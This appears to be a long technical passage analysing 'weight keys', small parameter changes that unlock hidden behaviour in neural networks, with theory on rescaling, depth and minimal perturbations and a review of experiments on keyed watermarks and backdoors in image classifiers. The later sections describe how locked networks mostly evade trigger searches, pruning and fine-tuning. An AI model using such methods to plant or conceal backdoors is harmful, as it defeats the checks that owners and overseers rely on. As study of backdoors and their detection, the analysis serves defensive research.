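The absolute size of a key depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any α > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by α does not change the function the network computes, because max(0, αz) = α·max(0, z).

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) used this symmetry to criticise the idea that trained networks do well on new data because they sit in flat regions, where small weight changes barely increase the error. The paper showed that rescaling can make such a region arbitrarily sharp, by several common measures of sharpness, without changing the function.

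The symmetry affects keys in the same way. Rescaling the keyed unit of the toy network by α = 1,000 raises its bias from 1 to 1,000 and lowers its outgoing weights from 1,000 to 1. The key now has to be 1 instead of 0.001, and the gain has fallen by the same factor. The locked and unlocked functions are exactly what they were. With α = 0.001, the key would be one millionth and the outgoing weights a million. To say that a key has size 0.001 is therefore to say nothing about how strongly it acts, unless one also gives the scale of the network. (The old key of 0.001 has almost no effect on the rescaled network, so rescaling is also a possible defence.)

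In a more extreme example, Dinh and colleagues shrink a network's first layer until its norm is some tiny ε, and enlarge the second layer to compensate. A change of norm ε, though tiny in absolute terms, can then set the whole first layer to zero, which makes the output the same for every input.

They also prove that the training loss of a ReLU network with one hidden layer is not Lipschitz continuous in the weights, unless the loss is constant. This means that no single number limits how fast the loss can change across all possible weights, so no general rule can convert the size of a key into a change of behaviour. The gain bound avoids this problem because it uses the norms of one particular network.

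Real networks can easily be rescaled by large factors. Tests of the watermarking method *HufuNet* (2021) included multiplying the parameters of each layer in three image classifiers by 2ⁿ, where n was a random whole number between −18 and 18, without changing the function of the whole model. Since 2¹⁸ is 262,144, a change of 0.001 in one of the original layers could correspond to a change of between about 0.000000004 and 262 after the rescaling.

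### Measures that survive rescaling

An obvious remedy is to divide the norm of the key by the norm of the layer. This removes the effect of scaling a whole layer, but units can also have different scales. The first layer of the toy network has two units. One carries x with a weight of 1, and the other is the keyed unit with a bias of 1. Four measures give the following values for the same key:

| Measure of the key | As built | Keyed unit scaled by 1,000 | Other unit scaled by 1,000 |
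|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute size | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Relative to the whole layer | 0.0007 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Relative to the changed parameter | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Path distance | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Scaling a unit unrelated to the key makes the key 700 times smaller relative to the layer. The ratio of the change to the parameter's starting value stays the same, because rescaling multiplies both by the same factor. This ratio is undefined if the parameter starts at zero, as Gajewski and colleagues' switching weight does.

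Rounding also limits how small a relative change can be. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.001 to 1 rounds back to 1, so the toy key would have no effect. In the usual 32-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.00000012.

The last row of the table uses a measure from Gonon and colleagues. A path runs from an input or a bias to the output, and its value is the product of the numbers along it. Rescaling a unit leaves these products unchanged, because it multiplies the numbers on one side of the unit by α and divides those on the other side by α. The path distance between two networks is the sum, over all paths, of the absolute difference between a path's values in the two networks. Gonon and colleagues proved that the output changes by at most this distance times the largest input entry or 1, whichever is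 larger. The proof requires that no weight changes sign.

In the toy network, four paths with non-zero values start at the keyed bias. Each goes through s₁ or s₂ and then one of the two output terms. Their values are 1,000 or −1,000 before the key and 1,001 or −1,001 after it, which gives a distance of 4.

A random key with entries between 0 and 1 will usually turn some negative weights positive, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly. We can handle this case by first moving every weight that changes sign to zero, then moving it to its new value, and adding the two path distances.

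A key that switches between clearly different behaviours therefore can't be small by this measure. When inputs lie between 0 and 1, changing the output by 1 takes a path distance of at least 1 at any scale. The key can still be small relative to the parameter it changes, because the locked network contains large contributions that cancel. The sum inside s₁ is 1,000 − 1,000, and the key raises the first 1,000 by one part in a thousand.

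A large distance between weights doesn't imply a large difference in behaviour either. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2020), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, proved that two networks can compute almost the same function even when no choice of weights for the two functions is close together. In their most extreme example, the outputs of a sequence of networks of one fixed shape shrink to zero everywhere, yet any weights that produce those outputs must grow without limit. A locked network could therefore behave almost the same as an honest one and still be far from it in parameter space.

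Petersen and colleagues also confirm that the function a network computes depends continuously on its weights. So for any one network and any bounded set of inputs, a key below a certain size cannot noticeably change the output.

### The smallest change that works

In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) calculate how large a weight change must be to produce a given change in the output. One of their aims is to find out how far a user can compress a network before it behaves differently.

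For a change to one layer they give an exact formula. Consider a single input with incoming activations z, and suppose the output would be as desired if the sums in the layer moved by v. The smallest Δ with Δz = v is then

Δ* = v zᵀ / ‖z‖²

The entry of Δ* in row i and column j is vᵢzⱼ/‖z‖², and the norm of Δ* is ‖v‖/‖z‖. For one unit with z = (3, 4) and v = 1, this gives the row (0.12, 0.16), with norm 0.2. The row (0.8, −0.6) from the last section has no effect on this input, so adding any nonzero multiple of it to Δ* would only make the change larger.

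A backdoor must also leave the outputs for other inputs unchanged, which can require a much larger weight change. Suppose a second input arrives as (3, 4.1), and its sum has to stay the same. The new row (a, b) must satisfy 3a + 4b = 1 and 3a + 4.1b = 0. The only solution is about (13.7, −10), whose norm of 16.9 is about 85 times the previous one. The general formula for several inputs multiplies the required changes by the pseudoinverse of the table of activations, a substitute for its inverse. The resulting weight change can be very large when two inputs that need different treatment have nearly the same activations. Someone adding a behaviour to a finished network has to work with the existing activations, whereas a designer who plans for the key can train the earlier layers to make them more distinct.

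The formula assumes that the later layers are locally invertible, meaning that small changes in the output can be traced back through them. ReLU satisfies this where its inputs stay positive. Elsewhere, Evans and Tanner use a substitute inverse, which gives an upper bound on the smallest weight change. They tested the exact formula on a five-layer network with leaky ReLU, a variant that is invertible everywhere. They retrained one layer at a time to change one label. Every successful weight change was larger than the predicted minimum, and the closest had a norm of 0.110, compared with a predicted minimum of 0.104.

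There is no such formula for changes to several layers at once. Evans and Tanner show that allowing more layers to change never raises the minimum, since the extra layers can stay as they are. They also give a lower bound for this case based on the margin γ, which is the correct class's score minus the next highest score. If L is an upper bound on how fast the scores change with the weights, changing the label requires a weight change of norm at least γ/(√2·L). The factor √2 appears because a change of norm d in the list of scores can change the difference between two scores by at most √2·d.

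For one image and a ResNet18 classifier, γ was 2.55 and L was about 564, so the bound is about 0.0032. Evans and Tanner then pruned the network by setting its smallest weights to zero. Pruning 10% of the weights produced a change with norm 0.0020, which is below the bound, and the label stayed the same. The label didn't change until they had pruned 17% of the weights, when the norm was 0.0914, almost 29 times the bound.

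This bound is less reliable for a network that somebody has prepared for a key. Evans and Tanner estimate L from the slope of the scores at the network's current weights, but the theorem needs an L that holds all the way from θ to θ + δ. If the ramp in the toy network started at δ = 0.001 and ended at 0.002, the slope with respect to the keyed bias would be zero in the locked network, so the estimate would not reflect the switch, even though a key of 0.002 would still trigger it.

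Their formula for L when only one layer changes has a different problem. It multiplies the later weight matrices together and takes the norm of the product. This is correct for the ten-layer linear network where they use it, but they state it for any activation that never increases the distance between two inputs, and it can fail for nonlinear ones such as ReLU. In the toy network, s₁ and s₂ have the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing ones, so their contributions cancel in the product, as do those of A and B. The formula therefore gives L = 0, which would mean that no change to the first layer could affect the output. Multiplying the norms of the matrices instead, as in the gain bound, avoids this error. It gives L = 4,470, so a key must be larger than about 0.0002 to move the output by 1, which is consistent with the 0.001 that the toy network needs.

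## The role of depth and of the layer that is changed

The parameter-space theorem requires more than four hidden layers and does not allow the key to be in the first or last layer. The toy network in the previous section has only three hidden layers and its key is in the first, but it still switches. Some of the theorem's restrictions are therefore unnecessary, and examining the layers one by one shows which are needed.

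### The last layer

No activation function follows the last layer, so if φ(x) is the list of activations that reaches it, the output is Wφ(x) + b. Adding a weight key Δ to W changes the output by exactly Δφ(x). Half the key therefore has half the effect on every input, so the output can't stay constant for small keys and then jump. Suppose the target for some input is 0 without the key, 0 with half of it, and 1 with all of it. The network's output with half the key is the average of its outputs without the key and with all of it. If all three errors were below 1/4, that average would be above (−1/4 + 3/4)/2 = 1/4, but the output with half the key would also have to be below 1/4, which is a contradiction.

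A classifier's label can still change abruptly, but at different points for different inputs. If the full key adds 4 to the second class's score, the label of an input with scores (3, 1) changes when just over half the key is applied, and the label of an input with scores (2, 1) changes at just over a quarter.

A designer who cares only about the locked and unlocked settings can still use the last layer. A hidden unit can respond to certain inputs while its outgoing weights are zero, and the key then connects it to the output. ReLU activations are never negative, so a key with only positive entries, like the random keys of Fu and Li, can raise scores but never lower them. This is enough for a classifier, because only the differences between scores matter. However, all the amplification has to happen before the key is applied. With a key of norm 0.001, φ(x) needs a norm of at least 1,000 to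 change the output by 1.

### The first layer

A weight key in the first layer changes Wx + b to (W + Δ)x + b. At x = 0 both equal b, so the locked and unlocked networks agree there for every key. If the locked network should output 0 at that input and the unlocked one 1, at least one of them is wrong by at least 1/2. Similarly, if an image codes black as zero, changing a weight attached to a black pixel has no effect on the output for that image. In later layers, a designer can create a constant nonzero activation for the key to multiply, but the designer cannot choose the input to the first layer.

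A bias change works at x = 0 as well as anywhere else. Finn and Levine get the same effect by appending a few trainable numbers to the input, which gives the first layer some inputs that do not depend on x.

First-layer bias keys have a weakness of their own. For a unit that computes max(0, 2x + b), adding 0.6 to the bias is the same as adding 0.3 to x. In general, if the key δ equals Wt for some list t, then

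Wx + b + δ = W(x + t) + b

and the unlocked network treats x exactly as the locked network treats x + t. A tester could then come across the hidden behaviour without the key, just by sending x + t. When the rows of W are independent, which requires at least as many inputs as units, every bias key has this form. A layer with 784 inputs and 128 units, the size Fu and Li use for handwritten digits, will almost always qualify, though x + t may not be a valid image. The repaired theorem escapes the problem because its keyed units have no incoming weights, so no change to the input can imitate the key.

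### The layers in between

When another hidden layer follows the key, the key and the input pass through an activation together, so halving the key does not necessarily halve its effect. For example, at x = 0.25 the two-hidden-layer network for |x − δ| outputs 0.25 with no key (δ = 0), 0.25 with δ = 0.5, and 0.75 with δ = 1.

For very small keys, even these layers act linearly. *Don't Forget the Nonlinearity* (2025) gives the formula for small changes to the parameters of activation functions, and the same chain rule applies to weights and biases. To first order, the change in the output is the local change multiplied by the weight matrices of all later layers, with each matrix row scaled by the slope of that unit's activation. In a ReLU network, the slope is 0 for units that are off and 1 for units that are on. As long as no unit turns on or off, the output changes linearly as a one-layer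 key grows. A sharp switch therefore requires at least one unit to cross its threshold as the key grows, and a later layer that uses the result.

### Two hidden layers for a bias, three for a weight

Fu and Li's proof never uses the specific depth of four. The repaired theorem needs only two hidden layers for a bias key. The first passes x and δ forward, and the second approximates any continuous function of both. The theorem still holds with more layers, because they can pass the result along.

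One hidden layer is too few if the key is a single bias. The output is then

c(x) + a·max(0, w·x + b + δ)

where c(x) collects all the terms that the key doesn't touch. As δ grows, this output never falls if a is positive and never rises if a is negative, and the direction is the same for every x. Now take the target xδ, with x and δ between −1 and 1. As δ goes from −1 to 1, the target should rise by 2 at x = 1 and fall by 2 at x = −1. If a is positive, the output can't fall at x = −1, so the errors at the two ends add up to at least 2 and one of them is at least 1. If a is negative, the same thing happens at x = 1. A network that always outputs 0 does no worse.

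Adding units doesn't help, because it only changes c(x). Extra layers before the key don't help either, because the argument still holds if any other function of x replaces w·x. The network needs a hidden layer after the key.

A weight key needs one more layer to supply a constant. With three hidden layers, the first provides the constant, the second contains the keyed weight and the third does the approximation. With two hidden layers, changing a single weight fails whichever layer the weight is in. A change to a first-layer weight has no effect at x = 0. A weight in the second hidden layer or the output layer multiplies a non-negative activation, so the effect of changing it again has the same direction for every input.

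The count changes if one number can alter many parameters at once. Suppose a key δ adds cᵢδ to the bias of each unit i, with the proportions cᵢ fixed in advance. Each unit then computes wᵢ·x + cᵢδ + bᵢ before its activation, which is what it would compute if δ were another input. The classical theorem applies directly, and one hidden layer is enough. For a key of one number, an arbitrary continuous target and a set of inputs that includes x = 0, the possibilities are:

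| What the key changes | Layers where it works | Fewest hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| One bias | first hidden to second-last hidden | 2 |
| One weight | second hidden to second-last hidden | 3 |
| All biases of a layer, in fixed proportions | first hidden to last hidden | 1 |
| All weights from a constant unit, in fixed proportions | second hidden to last hidden | 2 |

Fu and Li's construction is the kind in the bottom row, with the same key entries repeated for every unit. Their theorem gives the right range of layers for this case, since the second-last layer of a network is its last hidden layer, but the minimum depth it requires is too high. Their own experiments fall outside both limits, with keys in every layer of a three-layer network. Gajewski and colleagues used a single weight as the switch in a network with five hidden layers and suspected that fewer would be enough, and by this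 count three are.

### Gain from many layers or many paths

A deep network can amplify a small key without any large weight, because the gains of its layers multiply. For a total gain of 1,000, the gain per layer has to be:

| Later layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain per layer | 1,000 | 31.6 | 10 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

A narrow shallow network needs a weight near 1,000 to do the same, but a wide one can use weights of 1. If the keyed unit feeds 1,000 units and the next layer adds up their outputs, all through weights of 1, the effect arrives by 1,000 paths and the gain is 1,000. Williams and colleagues similarly note that in their own proof, every parameter stays below a fixed bound while the norms of the weight matrices grow with the width. Checking a network for unusually large weights would miss both designs.

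The position of the key matters more for a bias than for a weight. In a network of 11 layers, each of which doubles the signal in the relevant units, a bias key has a gain of 1,024 in the first layer, 32 in the sixth and 1 in the last. A weight key in layer r multiplies a constant that earlier layers have doubled r − 1 times, and each of the remaining 11 − r layers doubles the result. Its total gain is therefore 2^(r−1) × 2^(11−r) = 1,024 for every r.

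Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, studied in general when extra depth can replace large weights. One example is the function that multiplies the first of d inputs by 2^d. A network of constant depth can't approximate it if its width and weights grow only polynomially with d, but d layers with weights of 2 compute it exactly. Their main theorem concerns functions with values of ordinary size. If a network of constant depth k and polynomial width can approximate such a function with arbitrarily large weights, then a network of depth 3k + 3 can do it with polynomially bounded weights, under mild conditions on the inputs. The theorem limits only the average error, which leaves a gap when the input is a key. The ramp in the toy network takes up only a thousandth of the keys between 0 and 1, so an approximation could get it entirely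 wrong and still have a small average error.

### Depth and the size of the network

Composition also lets a deep network produce very complicated functions with few units. The tent function

T(u) = 2max(0, u) − 4max(0, u − 1/2)

rises from 0 to 1 as u goes from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 at u = 1. Applying it twice gives two teeth, and each further application doubles the number. Ten applications take ten hidden layers of two units each, 20 units in all, and produce a sawtooth with 1,023 bends between 0 and 1. A network with one input and one hidden layer gains at most one bend per unit, so it needs at least 1,023 units.

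Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, built a general theorem on this idea. For every k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units can approximate with an average error below 1/64 over the unit cube. With k = 20, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 units, and no network with up to 20 layers and 1,048,576 units can approximate it that closely.

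If u is the key, the ten-layer sawtooth gives 0 for a key of 0, about 0.98 for 0.001 and about 0.05 for 0.002. Its output rises and falls 512 times as the key goes from 0 to 1, which a shallow network can reproduce only with very many units. But a lock needs only one rise, or one rise and one fall. The ramp in the toy network has two bends and takes two units, and a narrow bump around a particular key takes three. Telgarsky's theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a switch needs a deep network, though it is relevant to the hidden behaviour itself if that behaviour oscillates this much.

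An extra hidden layer can also reduce the width a network needs when a function has many inputs. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, found functions of d inputs that a network with two hidden layers can compute with a width polynomial in d. A network with one hidden layer needs a width exponential in d to approximate these functions to better than a certain constant error, however large its weights. The functions depend almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin. Two hidden layers need less width because the first can compute the squares of the inputs and the second can compute a function of their sum.

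This means that a network with only two hidden layers, the minimum for a bias key, may have to be very wide. In that construction the first hidden layer only copies x and δ, so a single hidden layer has to do the whole approximation. The required width seems likely to grow very quickly when the behaviour depends on the distance between a long input and a long key. A third hidden layer allows the network to compute the squared distance first and then compute the behaviour from it. Eldan and Shamir average their error over all of space, so their bound doesn't transfer directly to a bounded set of inputs.

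For years, it was not known whether each further layer brings a similar saving. Vardi and Shamir showed that, for ordinary functions and inputs, proving such a saving beyond depth 4 would settle long-standing problems about Boolean circuits. *Every Layer Counts* (2026) claims an exponential hierarchy for all depths, using a construction that involves an exponential geometric scale. It also separates depth 4 from depth 3, counting the output layer, for a better-behaved function, but only when the shallower network has to match the function exactly. The lower bound in Krishnan and Mossel's *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) also applies only to exact computation. On n binary inputs, a network of depth d and width w can compute their function only if w^d is at least of order 2^n. With n = 40, that means a width of roughly a million at depth 2 and a thousand at depth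 4. But a small threshold circuit can approximate the same function to exponential precision. A classifier tolerates small errors in its scores, so we can conclude little about its hidden behaviour from lower bounds on exact computation.

With unlimited width, depth may matter even less. For a long time the best general result was that ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ hidden layers can exactly represent every continuous piecewise linear function of n inputs, the kind that ReLU networks compute. *Better Neural Network Expressivity* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) lowered this to ⌈log₃(n − 1)⌉ + 1, disproving a conjecture that the older figure was optimal. For 784 inputs, this reduced the number of hidden layers from 10 to 8. According to *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (2026), no such function was known in August 2026 to need more than two hidden layers. *Two ReLU Layers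 is All You Need*, a preprint from October 2026, claims to prove that two are always enough.

If that proof holds, some network with two hidden layers can exactly reproduce a ReLU network of any depth whose key changes the biases of one layer, because the output of such a keyed network is piecewise linear in x and δ together. The two networks would match for every input and every key, with the key spread over the first-layer biases of the two-hidden-layer network in fixed proportions, though that network might have to be enormously wide.

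### When the weight change comes from a gradient step

Finn and Levine's theorem about a single gradient step needs depth because the step can change one weight matrix only by a rank-1 matrix, which is the error signal as a column multiplied by the activations as a row. In their chain of N linear layers, the product of the changed matrices can differ from the original product by a matrix of rank N. Each layer contributes its own comparison between the training input and the test input, and a final network turns these comparisons into the desired output.

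That final network contains a switch much like the one in a locked network. It computes one function before the gradient step, when a certain group of activations is zero, and another after the step, when they are non-zero. The construction also requires that the label can be worked out from the gradient, which is true for squared error and cross-entropy but not for absolute error.

Finn and Levine tested the effect of depth on cubic polynomials. Each network was given 40 points of an unknown polynomial, took one gradient step and then had to predict other values. They varied the depth from one to five hidden layers while keeping the number of parameters at about 40,000, and deeper networks clearly did better. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks that received the polynomial's coefficients as inputs, and these gained nothing from a second hidden layer. Each result rests on only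 three training runs of one simple task, but the comparison indicates that the extra depth helped with learning from one gradient step, not with representing the polynomials.

This reason for depth does not apply when somebody writes a key directly into the parameters. It would apply again if the hidden behaviour were meant to appear after an ordinary training step, because whoever takes that step determines the weight change.

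### Residual connections and normalisation

Most large networks today are residual networks, in which each block adds its result to its input, so that z becomes z + F(z). Nobody seems to have extended the parameter-space theorem to such networks. The closest result is a corollary by Williams and colleagues, which extends their theorem on random weights and learned biases to residual networks with one hidden layer, provided the input and output have the same length.

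Suppose that F changes by at most ℓ times any change in its input. Each later block then multiplies the difference between the locked and unlocked networks by a factor between 1 − ℓ and 1 + ℓ. With ℓ = 1, ten blocks can reach a gain of 1,024. With ℓ = 0.1, they can reach only 2.6, and a gain of 1,000 takes at least 73 blocks. A plain ReLU layer can erase a difference completely, but ten residual blocks with ℓ = 0.1 preserve at least 35% of it. The minimum depth for a single bias doesn't change, because the skip connection adds the same x to the locked and unlocked outputs.

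Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values for the current input and divides by their standard deviation. A key that adds the same amount to every unit just before this step has no effect. Other keys can be greatly amplified. If a layer has two units with values 0 and δ, normalisation turns them into −1 and 1 for any positive δ, however small. In practice, programs add a small constant, typically 0.00001, to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. A key of δ = 0.001 then produces values of about −0.156 and 0.156, a gain of 156 without any large weight. This works only if all the units in the layer have nearly the same value without the key. If the other units already vary with a standard deviation of 1, the key passes through with a gain of about 1.

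Normalisation also limits how much amplification can come before the key. In a layer of N units, no normalised value can exceed √(N − 1), which is 32 when N is 1,025. The construction for a fixed key relied on a unit with an arbitrarily large constant output M. With normalisation, the designer would have to get M from the learned scale factors that usually follow it.

Batch normalisation uses averages over many inputs. These averages are fixed once training ends, so normalisation becomes an affine map, which the theory for plain networks already covers. But if somebody recomputes the averages after adding the key, a bias key placed directly before normalisation has no effect, because it shifts every value and the mean by the same amount.

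## What experiments with weight keys found

So far the keyed networks have mostly been theoretical constructions. Fu and Li trained theirs, and showed that ordinary training finds suitable parameters in networks people use in practice. The evidence is convincing for handwritten digits and less so for colour photographs. But the keys were large, so the study is weak evidence about small weight changes.

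### An ownership test built on a key

Fu and Li describe two older ways for the owner of a network to prove that a suspect network was copied from theirs. One is to write a mark into the weights, but this can reduce accuracy, and pruning or further training often removes the mark. The other is to train the network to respond to an input trigger. The owner can then check a copy just by sending it inputs, but a rival can use the same response to work out the trigger. With a weight key, the copy doesn't respond to the trigger until the owner adds the key.

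A trusted authority computes each key from a text that the user supplies, and the owner then trains the network around that key. The scheme would prove nothing if owners could choose their keys after training. The difference between any two networks of the same shape is a key, so anyone could train a second network to respond to their own trigger and present the difference as evidence.

The training objective sums one penalty for each of the four combinations of network and input. The target is the owner's chosen label when the unlocked network receives an image with the trigger, and the correct label in the other three cases. Training adjusts a single θ to fit all four cases, while the key stays fixed. To pass the ownership test, the unlocked network must get at most 5% of ordinary images and at most 5% of triggered images wrong.

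Fu and Li acknowledge that an attacker could plant a backdoor in the same way. They think this is unlikely in most settings because the attacker would need access to the network both during training and after deployment.

### Results by layer

The study uses three sets of images. MNIST contains 70,000 handwritten digits, CIFAR10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and GTSRB contains about 52,000 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The MNIST classifier has three fully connected layers, and the CIFAR10 classifier is a variant of VGG-16. The GTSRB classifier has three convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position in the image, followed by three fully connected layers. The trigger is a 6 × 6 patch of random pixel values in the top left corner.

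Each entry below gives the percentage of ordinary test images that a network labelled correctly, first locked and then unlocked:

| Layer with the key | MNIST | CIFAR10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| no key | 98.03 | 78.67 | 91.79 |
| 1 | 97.96 → 97.00 | 80.85 → 67.63 | 90.36 → 88.80 |
| 2 | 97.87 → 97.88 | 79.99 → 70.70 | 90.56 → 88.10 |
| 3 | 98.07 → 97.94 | 78.43 → 74.22 | 92.06 → 92.16 |
| 4 | – | 81.63 → 80.51 | 92.67 → 92.46 |

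In every case, the unlocked network gave at least 99.93% of triggered images the owner's label. The locked networks gave that label to about 10% of the digits and photographs and to less than 1% of the traffic signs. These rates are close to those of a network without a key. In the ten-class sets, about a tenth of the images already belong to the chosen class. Fu and Li don't report how often the locked networks gave triggered images their correct labels, although the training objective includes this.

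The locked networks were about as accurate as the ones without a key. Unlocking reduced accuracy more on CIFAR10, where the drop shrinks steadily from 13.2 percentage points with the key in the first layer to 1.1 points with the key in the fourth. An early key disturbs the input to every later layer, which may partly explain this. It can't be the whole reason, because a first-layer key reduced accuracy by only about one point, from 75.25% to 74.29%, in the sister study by Fu and colleagues, which also used a VGG-16 variant on CIFAR10. That study used a smaller trigger, and the two papers describe their keys somewhat differently.

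The error rates on test images also don't fit well with Fu and Li's report that such networks pass the ownership test, which has a 5% error limit. The unlocked CIFAR10 networks got more than 19% of ordinary test images wrong, and the unlocked GTSRB networks more than 7%. The formal definition of the test refers to the same dataset as the training objective, so Fu and Li may have measured errors on the training images, where errors are usually rarer. If so, a pass doesn't show that the copy works on images it hasn't seen before, which an owner would want.

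The three-layer digit network is too shallow for the parameter-space theorem, so its success is evidence about training and not about the theorem.

### How large the keys were

The entries of the real keys were random numbers between 0 and 1. The ownership study doesn't give the size of the trained weights, so we can't calculate the relative size of the keys exactly, but comparing them with typical starting weights gives a rough idea.

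In a common initialisation, the weights of a unit with n incoming connections start as random numbers between −1/√n and 1/√n. Their root mean square, a measure of typical size, is 1/√(3n). The key's is 1/√3, so the key is √n times as large as the initial weights it changes. That is about 11 times for a layer with 128 inputs and 28 times for one with 784. Training may enlarge the weights to suit the key, but those in the 128-input layer would have to grow to about 11 times their initial size to match it.

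Suppose the pixel values of a digit image lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 100. A key in the first layer then adds about 50 to the sum in every hidden unit, because its entries average 0.5. Without the key, the starting weights above would typically give a sum no larger than about 0.2, so a network can easily distinguish the two cases. In the construction for a fixed key, the designer had to supply a large constant to make a small key noticeable, but here the key is already large.

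Another part of the ownership study requires a large key. A rival might fine-tune somebody else's finished network (train it a little further) until it responds to the rival's own registered key. Fu and Li claim in Theorem 3 that this is as hard as training from scratch, provided the key has many non-zero entries and a large enough norm. They reason that such a key moves the network so far from its trained parameters that they are no longer a useful starting point. The proof is informal and treats the key as random with mean zero, although the keys in the experiments had a mean of 0.5. Fu and Li did not test the claim by trying to embed a second key.

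Changing a handful of weights can be enough to unlock hidden behaviour in a trained network. In the sister study, Fu and colleagues tested keys that fill a layer and also sparse keys, which change only one weight in the MNIST network and five in the CIFAR10 and GTSRB networks. With the sparse key, the MNIST network labelled 99.07% of ordinary digits correctly when locked and 99.01% when unlocked, and the unlocked network gave every triggered digit the chosen label. The corresponding figures were 77.4%, 76.8% and 98.38% on CIFAR10, and 89.92%, 89.96% and 99.93% on GTSRB.

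The sparse keys change few weights, but Fu and colleagues do not report how much those weights changed, so we don't know whether the keys are small in any other sense. They write that a sparser key makes a smaller perturbation, which is true only if the individual changes stay about the same size. Changing a single weight by 100 makes a perturbation with a larger norm than the random key for a whole 128 × 128 layer, which has a norm of about 74.

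### One hundred random keys

To test whether someone could guess a key, Fu and Li repeated the ownership test with 100 random keys, again with entries between 0 and 1, and all of them failed. If a guess succeeds with probability p, the probability of 100 independent failures is (1 − p)^100, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3%. The experiment therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3% of such guesses succeed. The true rate may be far lower, but it would take more trials to show that.

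The guesses were closer to the real key than one might expect, because all keys of this kind have entries that average 0.5. The typical distance between two such keys is about 71% of the norm of either one. Each guess therefore shifted the network's hidden units by roughly the right average amount but still didn't unlock it. This suggests that the networks respond to the key's detailed pattern as well as its overall size. This reasoning works for CIFAR10 and GTSRB only if Fu and Li measured errors on training images, because the real key also fails on test images.

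None of the guesses used the network's parameters, so the result bounds only the success of blind guessing. A search that uses white-box access could do much better.

### Searches for a trigger

Fu and Li also ran Neural Cleanse, a method for finding input triggers, on locked networks. For each class, it follows gradients to find the smallest pattern, measured by the sum of its absolute values, that makes the network assign images to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the network probably has a backdoor.

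On MNIST, the reconstructed pattern had a size of 77.7 for a clean network, 2.2 for one with an ordinary trigger-based watermark and 47.6 for the locked network. The real trigger covers 36 pixels with values of at most 1, so its size is at most 36. The locked network's pattern was larger than that, so the search had evidently found something else. On CIFAR10 the sizes were 71.8, 7.5 and 31.9, but the locked network's pattern worked on only 0.08% of images, so its size means very little.

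In both cases, Neural Cleanse classed the locked network as clean. It looks for a response to a trigger, and the training objective had penalised that response in the locked network. The result therefore shows that the training worked, but not how hard the key would be to find, because Neural Cleanse never changes the weights.

With only one locked network per dataset, it's also hard to tell whether the smaller patterns are a trace of the hidden behaviour or just chance. The sister study has better evidence on this. Fu and colleagues trained 50 MNIST networks of each type and ran three trigger searches on them: Neural Cleanse, TABOR and a third method, which they call NeuronInspect in the text and DeepInspect in the results. The locked networks had keys of a single weight. At the usual threshold, the searches flagged the following numbers of networks:

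| Type of network | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | Third method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Locked | 5 of 50 | 7 of 50 | 14 of 50 |
| Ordinary backdoor | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

For a locked or backdoored network, a flag counted only if the search also identified the right target class. Most locked networks escaped detection, as Fu and colleagues emphasise. But among the clean and locked networks, all 14 of the third method's flags fell on locked ones. If the method were equally likely to flag either kind, the chance of this would be about 2 in 100,000. Its average score for the target class was −2.09 in locked networks, close to the −2.18 in networks with ordinary backdoors. In clean networks, even the most suspicious class averaged −1.04.

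So even methods designed for a different problem could detect some difference between the locked networks and clean ones. A likely explanation is that the locked network must already contain most of what it needs to recognise the trigger, since a key of one number can't describe a patch of pixels. Training may have hidden its response to the trigger without removing every sign of it.

On the other datasets, Fu and colleagues ran the searches only once for each type of network, and those results are hard to interpret. At the same threshold, Neural Cleanse would have flagged the clean CIFAR10 network and missed the ordinary backdoor in a network for ImageNet32, a set of small photographs.

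### Pruning and fine-tuning

Pruning is a common defence against backdoors because units that respond to a trigger often do little on ordinary inputs, so removing the least active units may remove the backdoor. Fu and Li pruned the last convolutional layer of a locked CIFAR10 network. Removing 95% of that layer's units barely reduced the network's accuracy on ordinary images, whereas the accuracy of a network with an ordinary watermark fell to 55%. With 97% removed, adding the key still produced a network that passed the ownership test. Heavy pruning of one layer can therefore leave the hidden behaviour intact, but the experiment doesn't show what pruning the whole network would do. Pruning only this layer would also not remove any of the weights changed by a key in another layer.

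In the fine-tuning test, Fu and Li trained nine locked networks for another 100 passes through a fifth of the clean training data. Only one, a digit network, failed the ownership test, at the 91st pass. The trigger still worked when they added the key, but the unlocked network became less accurate on ordinary images. In the digit network with a first-layer key, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 92.18%, while the response to the trigger stayed at 100%. Almost nothing changed on traffic signs.

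The persistence is not very surprising. Fine-tuning without the key trains only the locked network, which already ignores the trigger, so the objective does not directly penalise the unlocked behaviour. Small adjustments to the weights are also unlikely to cancel a key this large. The result means that defenders cannot rely on ordinary fine-tuning on clean data to remove such a behaviour. Neither study tested defences aimed at weight keys, such as rescaling the hidden units.

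### Publication, replication and language models

Fu and colleagues published the sister study in the proceedings of ICMLA 2023, a machine-learning conference. *Feisi Fu's Homepage* lists it as accepted there as a long paper. The page lists no acceptance for the ownership study, but the list ends in December 2023. Fu's 2024 thesis discusses large language models only as a future direction.

There is no known independent replication of either study, and no known test of a language model that behaves normally until somebody adds a weight key. The experimental evidence for the full design therefore comes from one research group's work on small image classifiers.

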